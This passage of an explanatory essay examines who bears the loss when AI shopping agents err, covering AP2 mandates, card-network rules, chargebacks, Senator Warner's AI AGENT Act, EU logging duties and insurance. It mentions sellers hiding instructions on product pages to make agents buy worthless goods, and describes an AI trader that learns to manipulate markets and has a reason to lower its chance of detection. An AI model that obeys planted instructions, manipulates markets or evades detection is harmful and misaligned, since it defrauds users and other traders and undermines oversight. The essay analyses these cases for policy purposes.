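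6. The shop and the processor issue receipts that refer to the mandates.

A user who asked only for a search would not have approved a mandate, so the shop and the card company should both refuse the order.

AP2 gives less protection when the agent misunderstands the task, because the agent drafts the mandates. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* describes an agent that is allowed to spend "under $500 at travel merchants" and books the wrong flight. Every signature would be valid and every limit respected, so the mandate would support the seller against the user. AP2 also lets a shop accept a signature from a company on a list of trusted agent companies instead of the user's own, which makes the evidence only as reliable as the company that signed it.

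The protocol does not specify how long companies must keep mandates or how an investigator can retrieve them. It aims to supply evidence that AP2 says will help payment networks establish liability, but the networks still have to decide who pays. PayPal says participation currently depends on curated lists of trusted companies, so a company that cheats could lose its place. PayPal's examples of who answers for a purchase are the user, the merchant and the card issuer, but not the agent's company, even though its software made the mistake in the shirt case.

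Among the card networks, Visa lets users set limits and compares each agent's purchase with them in real time. According to TinyFish, Visa's rules preserve the cardholder's payment instructions, and order confirmations for 120 days, but not how the agent interpreted the request. Visa's consultants acknowledge that purchases made with no person present still need signed statements of intent and rules on liability. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports that American Express has promised to cover mistaken purchases by registered agents. This promise rewards agents for identifying themselves, whereas many websites offer no such reward.

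### When the money can come back

In a chargeback, the cardholder's bank reverses a card payment after a complaint. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that American credit card customers can dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. The shirt buyer may therefore be able to dispute the charge even if the law treats the agent as authorised. Consumers have less protection with electronic transfers. If a consumer gave the agent payment credentials, US law presumes that the transfer was authorised, even when the agent went beyond what the consumer intended.

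A chargeback moves the loss from the cardholder to someone else. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) says that the shop pays for a disputed agent purchase unless it wins the dispute or the network's authentication shifts liability for fraud to the card issuer. When an agent ignores an instruction, the shop cannot see that instruction, so making the shop pay does little to improve agents.

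Reversal still strengthens the case for allowing actions and tracing them. Let m be the share of an agent's payments that are wrong, X the amount, r the chance that a bank reverses a wrong payment and k the cost of handling a reversal. Without a check beforehand, the expected cost per payment is

m × [(1 − r)X + rk].

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 per cent of payments are wrong, each reversal costs $15 to handle, and asking the user to confirm a payment takes 25 cents' worth of their time.

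| Payment | r | Expected cost without confirmation | Worth confirming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 by card | 0.9 | $0.17 | No |
| $30, irreversible | 0 | $0.30 | Yes |
| $40,000, usually reversible | 0.9 | $40 | Yes |
| $40,000, irreversible | 0 | $400 | Yes |

If a small purchase can be reversed, the agent may not need to ask the user first, but for a large one even a one in ten chance that the money can't be recovered justifies asking. Reversal also depends on the user noticing the mistake in time, and Desai and Riedl recommend that agents explain what they have done so that users know when and how to reverse it.

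Reversal also weakens the motive for some frauds. A dishonest seller might hide instructions on a product page that make agents buy worthless goods. If banks reverse a share r of these sales, the seller keeps only (1 − r)g of the gain g, and Becker's condition for deterrence becomes

p × F > (1 − r)g.

If 80 per cent of sales are reversed, a penalty one-fifth as large is enough. Card networks also monitor the share of a merchant's sales that customers dispute, and they can expel a merchant with too many disputes. Chargeflow (2026) reports that Visa added duties for agent platforms in October 2026 but set no separate dispute thresholds for agent purchases. An honest merchant could therefore be expelled over disputes caused by customers' faulty agents, which gives it a reason to turn agents away.

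Nobody can reverse a typical cryptocurrency transfer without the recipient's cooperation, even if a public ledger shows exactly where the money went. There may also be no network that can expel the recipient. Escrow is one remedy, but it requires a trustworthy third party to hold the payment until the goods arrive. *VCAP-AP2* (Stone, 2026) proposes adding escrow and proof of delivery to AP2's signed permissions.

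### Senator Warner's bill

On 21 July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, mainly to promote competition. It would require online platforms with more than 50 million US customers to let users appoint outside agents, which would limit Amazon's freedom to refuse such agents. In return, the agents would have to meet rules on authority and records.

The June discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) defines a "custodial user agent" as software that a user expressly authorises to deal with a large platform in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". The user must have an easy way to withdraw that authority, and there must be a mechanism for telling the platform promptly. An agent may pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission, and the second agent then has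 the same duties.

The draft would require providers, including people who run an agent only for themselves, to register with the FTC before their agents use a platform's interface. They could register by declaring that they comply, and the FTC or an approved certifier would have 180 days to evaluate the declaration. Agents could get access before the evaluation is complete, so a dishonest provider might have months to operate.

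The agent would keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request. The draft gives the shop no right to see them. It also exempts records that the user has told the agent to delete, so a buyer who did order the shirt and then regretted it could erase the evidence.

A platform could refuse an agent if the agent's provider had not registered, its user had withdrawn consent, or it repeatedly facilitated fraud. The platform could also refuse an agent that failed the platform's security standards, but it would have to report that refusal to the FTC, and the provider could appeal. The FTC could remove a provider from the register or seek fines, counting each affected user as a separate violation.

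The draft gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, 180 days to identify or develop standards for limited and revocable credentials, agents' identities, auditable records and real-time revocation. Luitel notes that NIST's earlier concept paper, from February 2026, dealt first with agents inside organisations and left out those arriving from untrusted outside sources.

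The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that S. 5051 does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an authenticated agent exceeds its authority. The bill would thus help establish what happened in the shirt case, but not who pays. It is also written for agents that enter through a separate interface, and does not address those that work through the user's browser, as Comet does.

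Warner is the bill's only sponsor, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). Its prospects look poor. In late September, Senator Ted Cruz blocked a different AI safety bill that Warner had asked the Senate to pass by unanimous consent (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). S. 5051 will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

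### Logging duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires automatic event logging in high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

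The logs are meant to help people find risks and monitor the system. The Act does not require a signed link between each action and the authority for it, so a log could comply and still not resolve a dispute between companies. Ordinary shopping is not a listed high-risk use, so the shirt dispute would probably fall outside these duties even in 2028.

| Rules | What they record | Minimum storage time | Status in December 2026 |
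|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The user's limits, the order, the payment and receipts | None set | Published |
| Visa | Payment instructions and order confirmations | 120 days for confirmations | In force |
| S. 5051, June draft | The agent's actions for its user | None set | In committee |
| EU AI Act | Events in high-risk systems | Six months | Postponed |

### Deterring an agent nobody can blame

Records help less when they lead to people who did nothing wrong. Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *‘Hard AI Crime’*, consider an AI trader whose owner tells it only to maximise profit. It learns to place large orders and cancel them before they go through, which misleads other traders. A human who did this deliberately would commit market manipulation. But no human intended this or could reasonably have foreseen it, and the software lacks the moral capacities that criminal responsibility requires.

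Nerantzi and Sartor suggest giving up the search for someone to blame and asking how to deter the agent itself. They assume an agent that weighs expected gains against expected sanctions, as Becker's offenders do. In their example, lawful trading is worth 2 units. Manipulation is worth 10 if nobody detects it and 8 if somebody does, because of the damage to reputation. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, manipulation is worth

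0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.6,

so the agent manipulates the market. A sanction of 100 reduces the value to

0.2 × (8 − 100) + 0.8 × 10 = −10.4,

and the agent trades lawfully. Any sanction above 38 would be enough.

But the same calculation gives the agent a reason to avoid detection. If it can reduce the chance of being caught to 5 per cent, manipulation is again worthwhile, with an expected value of 4.9 even with the sanction of 100. A flat prohibition built into the agent would not have this weakness. Nerantzi and Sartor accept that such an agent is feasible, but argue that one based on costs may be simpler to build and could also handle cases where the law tolerates a breach, such as breaking a contract and paying damages. That is a good reason to use costs in contract disputes, but a poor one to use them for fraud, which the law aims to stop altogether.

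Agents built on language models may not make this calculation, as Gemini 3 Flash's choices in the toner experiment suggest. Somebody also has to build the sanction into the agent. The Max Planck Institute's research project *AI Crime* concludes that only people who fail to build in such a mechanism, or who delegate carelessly, are candidates for punishment. The threat of punishment then applies to people, and the mechanism they install limits the agent before it acts.

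### Operators who cannot pay, be found or foresee the harm

Holding people responsible deters them less when they have too few assets to pay for the damage they cause, a problem Shavell described. Suppose an operator with $5,000 runs an agent that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $500,000 of damage. The expected damage is $5,000, but the operator's expected loss is only $50, because it can't lose more than it has. Supervision that halved the risk would reduce the operator's expected loss by just $25.

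Compulsory insurance could correct this. An insurer that covered the full damage would charge at least $5,000, and could take $2,500 off the premium if the operator supervised the agent, which would give the operator a good reason to do so. But the insurer has to be able to check that the supervision takes place, or the operator could buy cover and take less care. Someone also has to turn away uninsured agents, since the operators with the least to lose are the least likely to buy cover.

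An operator who cannot be found will not pay a fine or an insurance premium. Licensing addresses this by requiring identification before granting access, as S. 5051's register would for large platforms. Licensing fails if an unlicensed agent can pass for a person or use a service that does not check for a license.

If the operator could not have foreseen the harm, the developer may have been better placed to prevent it. Senator Josh Hawley announced a bill in September 2026 that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A recklessness standard would probably not cover harm that nobody expected. At a Senate hearing the day after the announcement, the law professor Paul Ohm urged strict liability for developers, which does not require victims to prove fault.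 He also warned that hacking laws written for people may require proof of intent.

Strict liability would reach large developers, which can pay damages and test their models before release. It would work less well for an agent assembled from several companies' models, like the one that attacked Shambaugh, because a court would have to decide which model caused the harm. Strict liability could also make developers withhold useful products whose misuse they cannot control.

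Ordinary law sometimes works without these reforms. Desai and Riedl mention Air Canada, which was held liable after its customer service chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about a fare. The airline was easy to find, could afford to pay and had chosen to use the software. Many operators in this section's harder cases meet none of these conditions.

### Duties before and after the act

| Duty | When it works | Evidence so far |
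|---|---|---|
| Checking mandates and spending limits | Before payment | The card schemes are live, but the networks do not appear to have published how many mistakes the checks stop |
| Registration or licensing | Before access, and afterwards through removal | S. 5051 is not law. Phone companies removed from a similar register have returned under new names |
| Keeping logs | After the act | The EU duties do not yet apply |
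| Chargebacks | After payment | They return money to buyers, but their effect on agents' mistakes is unclear |
| Liability and insurance | After harm, though the threat may encourage care beforehand | Air Canada's case shows compensation, not deterrence |

Evidora's *Agentic Commerce, June 2026* (2026) reports that, in several categories, purchases by agents have higher chargeback rates than purchases by people. Agents may make more mistakes, or buyers may find it easier to disown a purchase they did not make themselves. Card networks could learn more by comparing disputes over similar purchases with and without a signed mandate. Fewer disputes over purchases with a mandate would not prove that agents made fewer mistakes, because a mandate can also make a justified complaint harder to win.
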